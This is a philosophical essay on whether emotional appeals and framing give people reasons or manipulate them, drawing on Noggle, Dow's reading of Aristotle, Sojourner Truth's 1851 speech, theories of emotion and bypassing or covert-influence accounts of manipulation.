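# Emotional Appeals and Framing: When They Give Reasons and When They Manipulate

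## The question and the terms it needs

Manipulation is a way of influencing what someone thinks, feels or does. People mostly disapprove of it, and philosophers usually distinguish it from both persuading someone with reasons and coercing them. Appeals to emotion and choices of wording are hard to classify this way because both honest advisers and con artists use them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) starts with an example. Irving wants Tonya to change her plan, but he has run out of reasons to give her and isn't willing to threaten her or use force. The entry lists ten things he might try instead. For example, he could make Tonya feel guilty for preferring her own plan, find something about the plan that frightens her and heighten the fear until she gives it up, or stir up an emotion that makes his option look better than it is.

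The description of that last tactic already includes a fault, since the option looks better *than it is*. The other two descriptions leave open whether Tonya has done anything to feel guilty about and whether the thing she fears is dangerous. The entry suggests that if Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulation.

The entry doesn't specify the two plans. Tonya might be about to take a job abroad when Irving says, "Think what this will do to your mother." In one version, her mother is healthy, has plenty of friends and has been urging her to go. Irving knows this and wants Tonya to stay because he would miss her. In another, her mother can't manage alone, and Tonya has arranged no care. Irving's words are the same in both versions, and Tonya may feel equally guilty. But in the second, her guilt draws her attention to a real reason not to leave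 without arranging care, while in the first she has very little to feel guilty about.

So a list of forbidden phrases or emotions won't separate manipulation from moral persuasion. The philosopher Robert Noggle made this point in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) with the example of a famine appeal. Suppose a speaker describes starving children in Rwanda in vivid detail, so that the listener feels sad enough to give the children's suffering the weight the speaker thinks it morally deserves. Noggle doesn't count this as manipulation, even if the method isn't rational. On his view, the difference depends on whether the speaker means to move the listener towards the attitudes the speaker thinks right or away from them. Other philosophers distinguish manipulation from persuasion differently, and much of the dispute is about how to do so.

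Political examples show the same split. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) discusses the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 US presidential election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite it as a textbook case of manipulation. Hardly anyone says that about Churchill's wartime speeches or public warnings about smoking, though these also aim to stir feeling. These intuitions are fairly firm, but they don't explain what makes the cases different. A voter in 1964 could have thought the fear of nuclear war entirely reasonable, so explaining what was wrong with the advertisement requires some account of what a good appeal to fear would have looked like.

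### Reasons, and what people make of them

In this report, a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of believing, feeling or doing something, whether or not the person notices it. The phrase "counts in favour of" is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses it to explain a *normative* reason, which it contrasts with a *motivating* reason, one that someone acts on. In its example, a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for the Chancellor to introduce it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because her husband's low-sugar drinks company will profit. That profit is her motivating reason, but it doesn't count in favour of the tax as a policy.

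People can also be wrong about which reasons they have. Derek Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and Motivation*, imagines jumping into a canal without noticing that it is frozen. The ice is a reason not to jump, but it can't move the jumper, who doesn't know about it. The belief that does move the jumper only appears to supply a reason to jump. The reasons a person has can therefore differ from the reasons they see or think they see, which can in turn differ from the reasons that actually move them. A smoker who can recite the risks but lights up anyway sees a reason not to smoke and isn't moved by it.

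Many emotional appeals work on people who already have a reason to act but don't respond to it, such as smokers who know the risks. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may give these smokers no new information, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation notes that such pictures are not obviously manipulative. That judgement would be hard to understand if "giving a reason" meant only "giving new information". It makes more sense if an influence can also help someone respond to a reason they already had.

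What *explains* an action is a separate question. An older version of the encyclopedia's entry on reasons, also titled *Reasons for Action*, uses Shakespeare's Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has led him to believe she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so no reason favours the killing. Her supposed infidelity moves Othello, and the fact that he believes in it explains his act. A manipulator like Iago can therefore supply a complete explanation of the target's action without supplying any reason that favours it.

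Reasons vary in weight and can compete. Someone may have a reason to tell a joke because it is funny and a reason not to because it will embarrass someone, and whether to tell it depends on which reason is stronger. An appeal can therefore point to a real reason and still mislead by exaggerating its strength. Even in the first version of the story, Tonya's mother will presumably miss her a little, and Irving's remark inflates that real consideration. There are also reasons for feelings as well as for actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coming election, which can be a reason to register to vote and also a reason to fear that things will get worse. We can therefore ask whether Tonya has reason to feel guilty, separately from whether she feels guilty.

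With reasons in place the other terms are short:

- An *emotional appeal* is an attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does by raising an emotion in them.
- *Framing* is the choice of words, reference point or emphasis in which someone presents a choice, as when a surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate.
- A *lever* is a means of influence that someone uses only for its effect on the target, whether or not it shows the target a reason.

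The image of the lever recurs throughout this literature with slightly different meanings. For Noggle, the levers are the target's beliefs, desires and emotions, and an honest adviser moves them just as a manipulator does. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason may serve as well as a good one. The definition above follows Mills. Under it, a true and relevant fact can be a lever if the speaker brings it up only because it works, and an emotional appeal need not be one.

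### Between persuasion and coercion

*Rational persuasion* is influence that works by giving someone considerations they can weigh. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, offer a stricter set of conditions, which they take to be enough for a clear case:

1. A brings it about that B adopts some attitude.
2. A does this only by giving B reasons for the attitude.
3. B adopts it because B recognises at least some of those reasons.
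4. A intends all of this.

The third condition rules out some cases in which a speaker gives reasons and the listener comes to agree. Robin McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, imagines someone who hears several arguments for higher taxes, does some research, and comes to support higher taxes on quite different grounds. This isn't rational persuasion, because the speaker's reasons didn't produce the change of mind.

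The second condition is the contested one. Mitchell and Douglas count only reasons that the persuader states outright. McKenna thinks this is too narrow, and describes a video of factory farming with almost no narration. Its makers want viewers to see the moral reasons against the practice, and viewers who change their minds for those reasons respond as rationally as they would to an explicit argument. Stating the reasons might even spoil the effect by drawing attention away from the pictures. McKenna also describes a historian who presents only facts, in a neutral tone, but selects them to make a favoured figure look far better than the full record would allow, and calls this clearly manipulative. How plain or emotional a message sounds is therefore poor evidence of whether it manipulates.

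*Coercion* is at the other end. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, reports that most philosophers since Robert Nozick's 1969 work have understood it as using threats to pressure another person's will. The usual example is the robber's "your money or your life."

Manipulation is supposed to lie between persuasion and coercion, and one way to interpret "between" is as a scale of pressure. Here *pressure* means influence that makes refusing worse for someone without amounting to coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King took this view in an early account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. For example, a doctor lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to keep the relationship friendly. This involves more pressure than persuasion, which involves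 none, and much less than coercion. But many manipulative acts involve no pressure, as when Iago manipulates Othello without making it worse for him to disagree.

It seems better to read "between" as "neither", but this only narrows down what manipulation could be, since it also includes influence that isn't manipulative. Someone who dresses up for a job interview is trying to make an impression, and one day's clothes are weak evidence of what a person is like the rest of the year. This is neither coercion nor, strictly speaking, rational persuasion, but it would be odd to call it manipulation.

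The word also covers some things that have little to do with emotion or framing. Noggle retells a case of Joel Rudinow's in which a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic convinces the police that he is suicidal by staging a scene on a water tower. He has told the admitting officer about the plan in advance, but the police's request that he be admitted leaves the officer no real choice. He gets his way with the officer by changing the officer's situation, whereas emotional appeals and framing work by changing people's minds, as he did with the police.

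### Whether it is manipulative, and whether it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates an *identification* question (which influences are manipulative?) from an *evaluation* question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, likewise expects a theory of manipulation to explain both what the term means and the moral status of manipulation. Few philosophers answer both questions at once by defining manipulation as wrongful influence. Under that definition, calling a particular guilt trip manipulative would imply that it was wrong without explaining why.

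Most philosophers allow that manipulation is sometimes justified. In the encyclopedia's example, Tonya is now a terrorist in custody who has hidden a bomb in the city, and Irving is the FBI interrogator who needs to find it before it explodes. If playing on her emotions is the only way to get the location, it is hard to believe he should refrain, even though doing so still looks like manipulation.

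Manipulation may be wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act to some extent, though here the lives at stake outweigh it. Or it may be wrong only *prima facie*, meaning that there is a presumption against it which can disappear altogether. The two views differ if Irving discovers an honest method that would work just as well. On the first view, he has a moral reason to switch to it. On the second, he has none if the presumption has disappeared. Marcia Baron combines the two views. She argues that the presumption disappears in some settings, such as a play that works on its audience's feelings or a feint in sport, and that where it remains, other considerations can still outweigh it.

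Shlomo Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, rejects even the presumption that manipulation is wrong. He argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case, and that manipulation is a "social lubricant" that human cooperation needs. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as manipulation. Cohen includes using non-rational means to calm another person's insecurities so that a conversation can go ahead. If a definition includes many harmless acts, it is less likely that everything it covers is even slightly wrong.

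An influence can also be wrong without being manipulative, so showing that Irving didn't manipulate anyone wouldn't show that he did nothing wrong. On Noggle's account, a racist who stirs up racial fear and sincerely believes the fear is appropriate doesn't manipulate anyone, but may still be acting worse than a cynic who only pretends to share the fear. Mitchell and Douglas argue that even rational persuasion can be wrong.

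### Three places to look

Three families of theory address the identification question, each focusing on a different part of the same act. On bypassing accounts, influence is manipulative if it avoids or impairs the target's deliberation. On trickery accounts, it is manipulative if the influencer is trying to produce a faulty state in the target: a false belief, an irrational desire, an emotion that doesn't fit its object, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. On indifference accounts, it is manipulative if the influencer chooses a method because it works, without regard to whether it shows the target a reason.

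The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the theories slightly differently, with pressure as a separate family, but notes that most of the writers it cites there claim only that *some* manipulation consists of pressure. Pressure is then mainly a set of awkward cases, such as sulking and nagging, that any of the three theories has to explain, rather than a rival theory.

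## How an emotion can give someone a reason

In *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, Jamie Dow (2019) gives one account of what makes an emotional appeal good. He starts with two claims that most people would accept. The first, which he calls *propriety*, is that persuasion should convince people on grounds that help to justify the conclusion. The second, *anti-austerity*, is that persuasion doesn't have to be dispassionate.

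It is hard to accept both propriety and anti-austerity. If a speech wins by making its audience angry, and anger only makes people agree more easily, then the anger gives them no grounds for the conclusion and the speech violates propriety. Dow expects that people who notice the conflict will give up anti-austerity, which he thinks would be a mistake. Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" and Emmeline Pankhurst's "Freedom or Death" were plainly emotive, and hardly anyone thinks that made them illegitimate. Dow also argues that requiring calm speech would favour white, middle-class men over women, ethnic minorities and working-class people, whose styles of persuasion are often more emotive. That is a good reason to hope that anti-austerity is true, but it doesn't show how an emotion could justify a conclusion.

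Dow means *epistemic* justification, which a belief has when the person formed it on a basis that makes it more likely to be true. He limits his account to persuasion that aims at belief, so it leaves out the smoker who already believes everything on the warning label.

### Aristotle's emotional proofs

Dow takes his solution from Aristotle, whose *Rhetoric* lists three means of persuasion that a speaker can build into a speech: the character the speaker displays, the emotions the speech stirs in the listeners, and the argument itself. Dow translates the Greek word for all three, *pistis*, as "proof" and takes Aristotle to mean that each can give listeners proper grounds for conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) translates it more neutrally as "means of persuasion" and also reports a rival reading, in which argument is central and the other two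 mostly help to get it across.

The strongest support for Dow's reading comes from Aristotle's instructions for arousing particular emotions in the second book of the *Rhetoric*, which begin from definitions. Anger, for example, is a painful desire for revenge for an undeserved slight against oneself or someone close. A speaker who wants the jury to be angry with someone therefore has to make them think that this person slighted them and had no right to. Aristotle defines fear as pain or disturbance at imagining some destructive or painful evil to come, and adds that the evil must seem close. So a speaker who needs to frighten an audience should point out that the same thing has happened to stronger people, and to people like them. If these claims are true and relevant, they are evidence of danger. The audience becomes afraid because of considerations that bear on whether it should be.

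The emotion then pushes judgement in a particular direction. Dow contrasts this with what he calls the "coffee and cigarettes" view, that emotion merely makes listeners more alert. Coffee might help a jury follow both sides, whereas anger at the defendant favours the prosecution.

But an emotion that pushes judgment in a particular direction may still distort it. In Aristotle's example, a friendly juror thinks the accused did little or no wrong, while a hostile one thinks the opposite. They are judging the same act, so at least one of them is mistaken. Aristotle opens the *Rhetoric* by attacking rival teachers for relying on pity and anger, and compares moving a judge with such emotions to warping a carpenter's rule before using it.

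Scholars have explained the apparent contradiction in several ways, including that an editor was inept or that Aristotle changed his mind. A more recent explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Christof Rapp and, in a different version, to Dow, is that Aristotle is criticizing ready-made devices that have nothing to do with the case. For example, a defendant on trial for theft might bring his weeping children into court. Their tears are irrelevant to whether he took the money, though they might be relevant to the sentence. If this explanation is right, Aristotle requires emotional appeals to be relevant. He says much less about how strong the emotion should be, and according to the encyclopedia, the *Rhetoric* never discusses whether the emotions it teaches speakers to arouse are appropriate.

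### Sojourner Truth's argument

Dow's main example is a speech that Sojourner Truth, an abolitionist who had escaped from slavery, gave at a women's rights convention in Akron, Ohio, in 1851. He uses its popular title, "Ain't I a Woman?", but the text he quotes doesn't contain the phrase. Balkansky (2021), in *Sojourner Truth's Most Famous Speech*, traces the title to a version that Frances Gage published in 1863. Dow's text matches an earlier version that Balkansky considers more reliable, which Marius Robinson, a secretary of the convention, printed within three weeks of the speech.

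In Robinson's version Truth says that she has ploughed, reaped, husked, chopped and mowed, and that she can carry as much as any man. Turning to intellect, she asks why, if a woman has a pint and a man a quart, the woman can't have her little pint full. Men needn't worry that women will take too much, because they can't take more than the pint will hold. The poor men, she says, seem to be all in confusion. Dow sets out the argument roughly like this:

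1. Women have muscle, and they plough, reap, carry and eat on a par with men.
2. So women contribute impressively to society. *(admiration)*
3. It is unjust to treat such admirable contributors so much worse than men, without even letting them fill their pint. *(indignation)*
4. Opposition to women's suffrage comes from confused men who fear that women will take more than the pint can hold. *(ridicule)*
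5. People shouldn't oppose a reform when opposing it would be both unfair and ridiculous.
6. Opposing votes for women is unjust (from 3) and absurd (from 4).
7. Therefore we should not oppose women's suffrage.

A listener could follow all of this without feeling anything. Dow suggests that a listener can also reach steps 2 to 4 through emotions. Admiring women for their work involves taking the work to be impressive, which is step 2. Being indignant about how they are treated involves taking the treatment to be unjust, which is step 3. Finding the opposition ridiculous means taking it to be absurd, which step 6 depends on. Each emotion is an interim conclusion that is supported by the facts in the speech and then supports the verdict.

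Setting the argument out like this also shows where someone could resist it. Step 3 assumes that people who contribute equally deserve equal treatment, which Truth doesn't argue for. Step 4 seems weaker, because the ridicule is deserved only if her opponents had the fear she describes, and an audience can enjoy laughing at a position nobody holds. The passage also asks for women's "rights" without mentioning the vote, so Dow added the suffrage in the conclusion. None of these gaps comes from the speech's emotion, since the argument would still have them if Truth had read out the seven steps in a monotone.

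As Dow says, whether audiences actually reason this way is an empirical question. He claims that they could, and that if they did, they would be responding to grounds.

Theorists of argument disagree about how common this is. Manolescu (2006) surveys their positions in *A Normative Pragmatic Perspective on Appealing to Emotions in Argumentation* and cites Trudy Govier's view that emotional appeals aren't good reasons for belief or action. Alan Brinton holds that some are legitimate, if they rest on reasonable beliefs. He analyses an appeal as an argument *for* the emotion. One premise describes the circumstances, another is that such circumstances call for indignation, and the conclusion is that the listener ought to be indignant. This explains how step 2 leads to step 3, and Dow's reconstruction adds how the indignation leads to the verdict.

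Manolescu proposes instead that an emotional appeal can give someone a pragmatic reason to accept a premise. In her example, an anti-slavery declaration of 1833 appeals to patriotism by echoing the Declaration of Independence, so that a reader who rejects its premise risks looking unpatriotic. That risk is a reason not to reject the premise in public, but it isn't evidence that slavery is wrong. An appeal that worked only in this way wouldn't meet Dow's standard.

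### Jonah at Nineveh

Dow gives three conditions that emotional persuasion of this kind has to meet:

1. The audience must actually make the inference, believing the conclusion because the premises are true or likely.
2. The premises must contribute justification to the conclusion.
3. If the audience doesn't perceive that the premises are true, it must accept them as true or likely and not merely entertain them.

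He illustrates the second with the biblical story of Jonah, who warns the people of Nineveh that their city faces destruction and frightens them into changing their ways. The inference is that if a terrible destruction is coming, they must do all they can to avoid it, and since one is coming, they must do all they can.

People in Nineveh can meet the first condition without having thought about logic, because people can make an inference competently without having a view on why it is valid, whether the argument is calm or frightening. But someone who repents only because the neighbours are repenting doesn't meet this condition, however frightened they are. The third condition excludes someone who shudders at Jonah's words as they might at a ghost story.

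The second condition is the hard one for Jonah to meet. His listeners can be sure that they should avoid a catastrophe if one is coming, so whether their fear is justified depends almost entirely on their grounds for thinking that one is. If all they have is a stranger's word, their fear has weak support, and so does any conclusion they draw from it. Dow imagines a variant in which Jonah shows them armies massing on the nearby hills. The Ninevites might be no more frightened than before, but their fear would be much better justified.

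Dow offers these conditions as necessary, but they can't be sufficient, because a skilled liar can meet all three. Iago plants evidence of Desdemona's infidelity. If that evidence would persuade a sensible person, then Othello's jealousy is justified, just as a false belief can be justified by good but misleading evidence. To explain what is wrong with his jealousy, we also have to ask whether Desdemona has been unfaithful.

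### What an emotion would have to be

The second and third conditions also restrict what emotions can be. To play the role Dow gives it, an emotion must be something a person can have on better or worse grounds, and having it must involve taking something to be true.

A *judgement theory*, such as Robert Solomon's or Martha Nussbaum's, easily explains how an emotion can give someone a reason. To fear a dog is to judge that it is dangerous, and judgements can serve as premises. But people go on fearing dogs they know to be harmless. A judgement theory seems to imply that they contradict themselves, yet the conflict doesn't feel like a contradiction. Dow reports Sabine Döring's point that it is much less irrational than sincerely saying "it's raining, but I don't believe it". Dow thinks it is enough that emotions resemble beliefs in the two required ways, whether or not they are judgements.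 He thinks Peter Goldie's theory, on which emotions are a distinct kind of state that responds to reasons, would also work.

*Thought theories* hold that an emotion can rest on a thought the person doesn't accept as true. This would explain pity for Anna Karenina, who never existed. It also means that some emotions can't supply premises. If a charity asks people to imagine a hungry child, their pity for the imaginary child is no reason to believe that any real child is hungry. Thought theorists can accept this, since they allow that other emotions rest on beliefs. The charity would have to show that real children are hungry, and people could then pity them.

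Perceptual theories are the main rivals. According to *Emotions, Perceptions, and Emotional Illusions*, they hold that fearing something is perceiving it as fearsome, and being ashamed of something is perceiving it as shameful. This fits the case of someone who fears a harmless dog, because the dog seems fearsome to them just as a straight stick looks bent in water. But nobody needs a reason for seeing a stick as bent, and perceptions aren't justified or unjustified. If emotions are perceptions, they would have to support conclusions as evidence, the way seeing does.

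Michael Brady objects, and Dow agrees, that emotions don't seem to be evidence. If a reliable colleague says it's raining and you then step outside and see the rain, you have more evidence than before. Now suppose you're in a field with a bull and can see its sharp horns and rapid advance, which are good reasons to think it dangerous. You also feel afraid. On the perceptual theory, your fear should count as further evidence, as seeing the rain did, but it doesn't seem to strengthen the case at all. Similarly, someone listing the evidence that women are treated unjustly wouldn't include their own indignation.

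Dow's second objection is that a perceptual theory can't easily explain why some emotional arguments justify their conclusions better than others. The theory has to appeal to better and worse conditions for perceiving, as daylight is better than fog for seeing. It is hard to say what the equivalent of daylight would be for indignation, other than good evidence of injustice. Vividness won't do, because a jealous person can vividly picture an imaginary affair. But if the quality of an emotion depends on the evidence behind it, emotions seem to be justified by evidence, as beliefs are.

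Perceptualists have several replies. Tappolet, in *Emotion and Perception*, concedes that emotions depend on other states: you have to see, remember or imagine the bull before you can fear it. She argues that perception, broadly understood, is an awareness of things and their qualities that needn't be direct. Emotions would qualify because, among other things, they can be correct or incorrect and arise automatically in response to the world. She doesn't mind if others call them "quasi-perceptions". Yip (2025), in *Honing the Haptics of the Heart*, compares emotion with touch, in which we learn about an object through how it affects us. Yip adds that children learn to regulate their emotions along with the people around them, which could explain why adults' emotions are open to criticism when their eyesight isn't.

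These replies make it more plausible that emotions are a kind of perception, but they don't explain what fear of the bull adds once you've seen its horns. Vahid (2025) addresses this more directly in *The perceptual model*. He argues that the charge that emotions are only proxies for the real reasons overlooks the difference between the reasons there are and the reasons someone possesses. The ice in Parfit's canal was a reason not to jump, but the jumper didn't possess that reason. Döring, in *Seeing What to Do*, calls emotions affective perceptions and argues that rational motivation depends on them. On her view, the fear might connect your reason to run with your running, even if it doesn't make the danger more certain.

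In one kind of case, a feeling does seem to be evidence. A walker may become uneasy in a field before noticing why. If the walker's unease has usually been a response to real danger, it is some evidence of danger now. This is little help to a persuader, though, because unease is evidence only when danger tends to cause it. If a film-maker produces the unease with low strings and a slow zoom, the viewer would have felt it whether or not there was any danger, so it is no longer a sign of danger.

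So Brady seems to be right about the evidence. An emotion that a speaker arouses is as good a ground as the support the speaker gives for it. This is consistent with Dow's account, and also with a perceptual theory, provided the theory doesn't count the emotion as additional evidence.

### Fit, proportion and salience

An emotion *fits* when its object is as the emotion presents it. Fear of a dog fits only if the dog is dangerous. Fitting is different from being justified. A bank clerk's fear of a convincing toy gun is justified but doesn't fit, because the gun can't hurt anyone. Othello's jealousy doesn't fit either, however good Iago's evidence was. If Jonah was right about Nineveh but gave no evidence, his listeners' fear fitted but had little to justify it.

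Fit also doesn't depend on what people happen to feel. The philosopher Justin D'Arms, in an interview with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, describes a teenager who has become convinced that being gay is no worse than being straight but still feels deeply ashamed, because his family and society condemn it. He thinks that being gay isn't shameful, which isn't a claim about how he or anyone else feels, so a survey couldn't refute it.

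D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson separate fit from other ways of assessing an emotion. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of their book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, gives the example of a racist joke, which can be funny, so that amusement fits, even when there are strong moral reasons not to be amused. D'Arms and Jacobson call it the *moralistic fallacy* to conclude from those moral reasons that the joke isn't funny. Fit is also separate from usefulness. Fear may hinder a climber on a narrow ledge, but it still fits because the drop is dangerous. Yao questions how sharply D'Arms and Jacobson can separate fit from morality, and guilt is an obvious test because it seems to be about having done something morally wrong. But even with guilt the two assessments can differ. It might be cruel to make a dying man feel guilty about a wrong he really did, even though his guilt would fit.

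Speakers often defend emotional appeals by their results. A charity may say that its guilt-inducing letters save lives. That could justify sending the letters, but it doesn't affect whether the recipients have anything to feel guilty about.

*Proportion* is the match between the strength of an emotion and the importance of what it is about. In an example Tappolet borrows from C. D. Broad, intense fear might suit a furious bull but not a mildly irritated cow. Both animals can hurt you, so fear of either may fit to some degree, but terror of the cow is too strong.

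*Salience* is how strongly something stands out in a person's attention. Ronald de Sousa argued in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that emotions affect what people notice, which questions they pursue and which inferences they are inclined to draw. Brady, quoted by Tappolet, similarly says that fear and shame "capture and consume attention". A frightened parent at a beach watches the water and loses track of the conversation, which is appropriate if the current is strong. An emotional appeal can misdirect attention without stating anything false, by making a minor consideration so salient that the audience overlooks a major one. Noggle includes norms about what deserves attention in his definition of manipulation.

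### When fear, guilt and hope fit

Fear presents something as a threat to oneself or to someone or something one cares about. It fits when the threat is real, even if the harm never happens, and its strength should depend on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. In the biblical story, God spares Nineveh because its people repent, but this doesn't show that they were wrong to be afraid. Aristotle says that people feel fear only while they see some chance of escape, because fear makes them think about what can be done. An honest appeal to fear must therefore describe both the danger and the way out accurately. Speakers who are accurate about the danger can still mislead people about whether their proposal would protect against it.

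Guilt presents something one has done, or failed to do, as a wrong for which one is responsible. It fits only if the act or omission was wrong and one was responsible for it. Tonya's guilt about leaving a mother who can't manage alone fits if she has arranged no care. A driver who hits a child through no fault of his own may feel guilty for years, and his friends will rightly tell him that he isn't to blame, though they might be uneasy if he felt nothing. The strength of guilt should match the seriousness of the wrong and the person's share in it. Appeals can easily induce too much guilt when many people share responsibility. Someone who hasn't given to a famine appeal may have reason to feel some guilt, but not as much as a person who caused the famine.

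Hope presents an outcome as good and as possible but not certain. It fits when the outcome would in fact be good and has a real chance of happening. It is less clear how strong the hope should be at given odds. A patient with a 5% chance of recovery may hope for it intensely without error, because so much is at stake, but would be wrong to expect it. Dow quotes Aristotle's remark that a pleasant prospect seems both good and likely to people who are eager and hopeful. A clinic selling the patient a treatment can exploit this by raising the patient's hope without mentioning the odds, so that a 5% chance feels like an even one.

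### A fitting fear that is too strong

Suppose Priya has migraines two days a week and finds a drug that stops them. In people like her, the drug raises the yearly chance of a dangerous blood clot from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. (The figures are invented.) Her brother, who distrusts drug companies, sends her a video about a young woman who died of such a clot while taking the drug. Everything in the video is true. Priya is terrified and stops taking the drug.

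Some fear is warranted, because clots can kill and the drug does make one more likely. But Priya's terror would suit a risk of perhaps 1 in 10, and if 10,000 people like her took the drug for a year, there would be about one extra clot among them. Even if every clot were fatal, she would be accepting about a hundred days of migraine a year to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying.

There is no exact scale for this, since nobody can feel the difference between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in 20,000, and Priya may reasonably be more cautious than her brother. But she can compare her fear with her own reactions to other risks. If she would accept the same extra chance of a clot from a long flight to see a friend, and barely think about it, her fear of the drug is out of proportion to how much she minds such risks elsewhere.

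In the form Dow uses, Priya's reasoning is "this drug is dangerous, so I should stop taking it". The premise can mean that the drug carries some danger, or that it is dangerous enough to outweigh the relief it brings. The video justifies the weaker claim, but that claim doesn't support stopping. The stronger claim would support stopping, but one death doesn't justify it. Because her fear is strong, Priya moves from the weaker claim to the stronger one without noticing that she has changed premises.

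Her brother could have sent the same video with the figures attached. Experiments would have to show whether hearing a small number reduces people's fear, but he would at least have given her the information she needed to correct hers.

### Whether the facts do all the work

Someone might accept all of this and conclude that emotions are redundant. The horns show that the bull is dangerous, and the ploughing and reaping show what women contribute. If an emotion is only as good as the facts behind it, the speaker could just state the facts.

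Dow considers a version of this on which the facts produce a belief and an emotion with much the same content, and only the belief persuades, while the emotion is a by-product. He replies that this doesn't do justice to our sense that the emotion itself plays an important part in persuading us. That reply is fairly weak on its own, since the sense could be mistaken. A better reply is that an emotion can contribute something even if it adds no evidence. An intermediate result in a mathematical proof follows entirely from the axioms, but many readers couldn't reach the theorem without it. Similarly, a man could accept every fact in Truth's speech and never put them together as an injustice. If he becomes indignant, he has put them together. He might also have done so by forming a belief without the emotion, so the emotion isn't indispensable, but it may well be how he does so.

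If a picture of a diseased lung frightens a smoker who already knows the risks, her response may become more proportionate to them, even though her beliefs haven't changed. Dow's account doesn't explain this because it covers only how people form beliefs. Döring's explains it better because she holds that the emotion connects a reason with the motivation to act on it.

Brady suggests that emotions make a third contribution by motivating people to look for reasons bearing on whether the emotion is accurate. Dow is reluctant to explain legitimate persuasion this way, because an appeal's legitimacy would then depend on what the audience went on to find, which the speaker doesn't control. He also doubts that listeners could feel an emotion, search for reasons, find them and form a new belief while someone is still speaking. The second objection is weaker outside the lecture hall, since the smoker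 and Priya have all evening to look up the figures.

But a search that begins in fear may be unbalanced. Priya might spend the evening reading about clots and never look up what years of untreated migraine do to people.

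## Bypassing accounts: manipulation as influence that avoids deliberation

Manipulation contrasts with rational persuasion, which suggests that manipulators bypass their targets' reasoning. Subliminal advertising, as people usually imagine it, would be a clear example. A message urging you to drink Coke appears on a screen too briefly for you to notice, and you later buy a Coke without having considered the message. Almost everyone would call that manipulation.

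In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) rejects the claim that manipulators bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities, which he describes as the closest thing philosophers have to a dominant view. He thinks people believe it partly because it fits so many cases, and partly because they think so highly of rational persuasion that they assume nobody could use it to manipulate anyone.

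The view also has a practical attraction. If manipulation depends only on whether an influence bypasses deliberation, we can identify it without deciding whether the target has anything to fear or feel guilty about. Two people who disagreed in 1964 about how dangerous Goldwater was could still agree on whether the "Daisy" advertisement bypassed voters' judgement. But this depends on what "bypassing" means, and philosophers have used the word in several ways.

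### Influence without deliberation

In the most literal sense, bypassing someone's deliberation means making them act without using it. The clearest examples come from debates about free will. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man called Black who could determine what another man chooses by controlling what happens in his brain. Alfred Mele imagined a dean who wants an academic called Beth to work harder and hires psychologists to brainwash her. They give her the values of a tireless scholar and remove whatever used to compete with them, without her own judgement playing any part.

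If manipulation had to bypass deliberation, it would be very rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hypnosis and subliminal messages are almost certainly much less effective than people imagine, and that none of the ten tactics Irving might try on Tonya would count as manipulation on this account. Tonya still thinks about what to do when she feels frightened or guilty.

Eric Cave's theory of *motive manipulation* is more realistic. Cave distinguishes a person's *concerns*, the things they consciously favour, from motives they aren't conscious of. A motive manipulator works on the unconscious motives. Gorin uses an example of Cave's in which a man has grudgingly agreed to see a play with a friend. Halfway to the theatre, he triggers her compulsive tendency to check the stove, and she turns back, so they miss the play, as he intended. She never changed her mind about whether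 the play was worth seeing.

Cave doesn't claim that all manipulation works this way, and most emotional appeals don't. Tonya knows that she feels guilty and could probably say what about.

### Hidden influence

Someone can deliberate carefully and still be unaware of something that affects the result. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested in 1981 that manipulation is influence that the target doesn't know about or understand. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the best-known version of this view, defining manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. An influence is covert if the target isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

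On this view, a robber and an honest adviser both operate openly. Manipulators hide their influence, which explains why their victims feel "played" when they find out. Lying is one form of hidden influence. For example, someone who wants their partner to clean the house might falsely say that the partner's mother is coming to visit. Hidden influence can also work on emotions. A film-maker's low string music does this if viewers barely notice it and attribute their unease to the pictures. They can then think about what the pictures show, but not about the music.

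The usual objection is that a lot of manipulation, such as nagging, peer pressure and many guilt trips, isn't hidden. In *Modulated feelings*, Fischer and Illies (2018) cite Joel Rudinow's example of a woman who poses seductively just before her husband leaves for his weekly poker game. She doesn't hide that she wants him to stay at home, and he does.

Susser and colleagues reply that people who use such tactics openly have usually tried to conceal them and failed. This doesn't seem right about the teenager who nags for a phone, who never tried to conceal anything. They also argue that once the target knows about an influence, it becomes one more thing to take into account. But knowing about an influence doesn't always stop it from working. Fischer and Illies point out that people can calm themselves with pleasant mental images even when they know how the technique works. Similarly, a donor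 may know why a charity chose a photograph and still be unable to look at it calmly.

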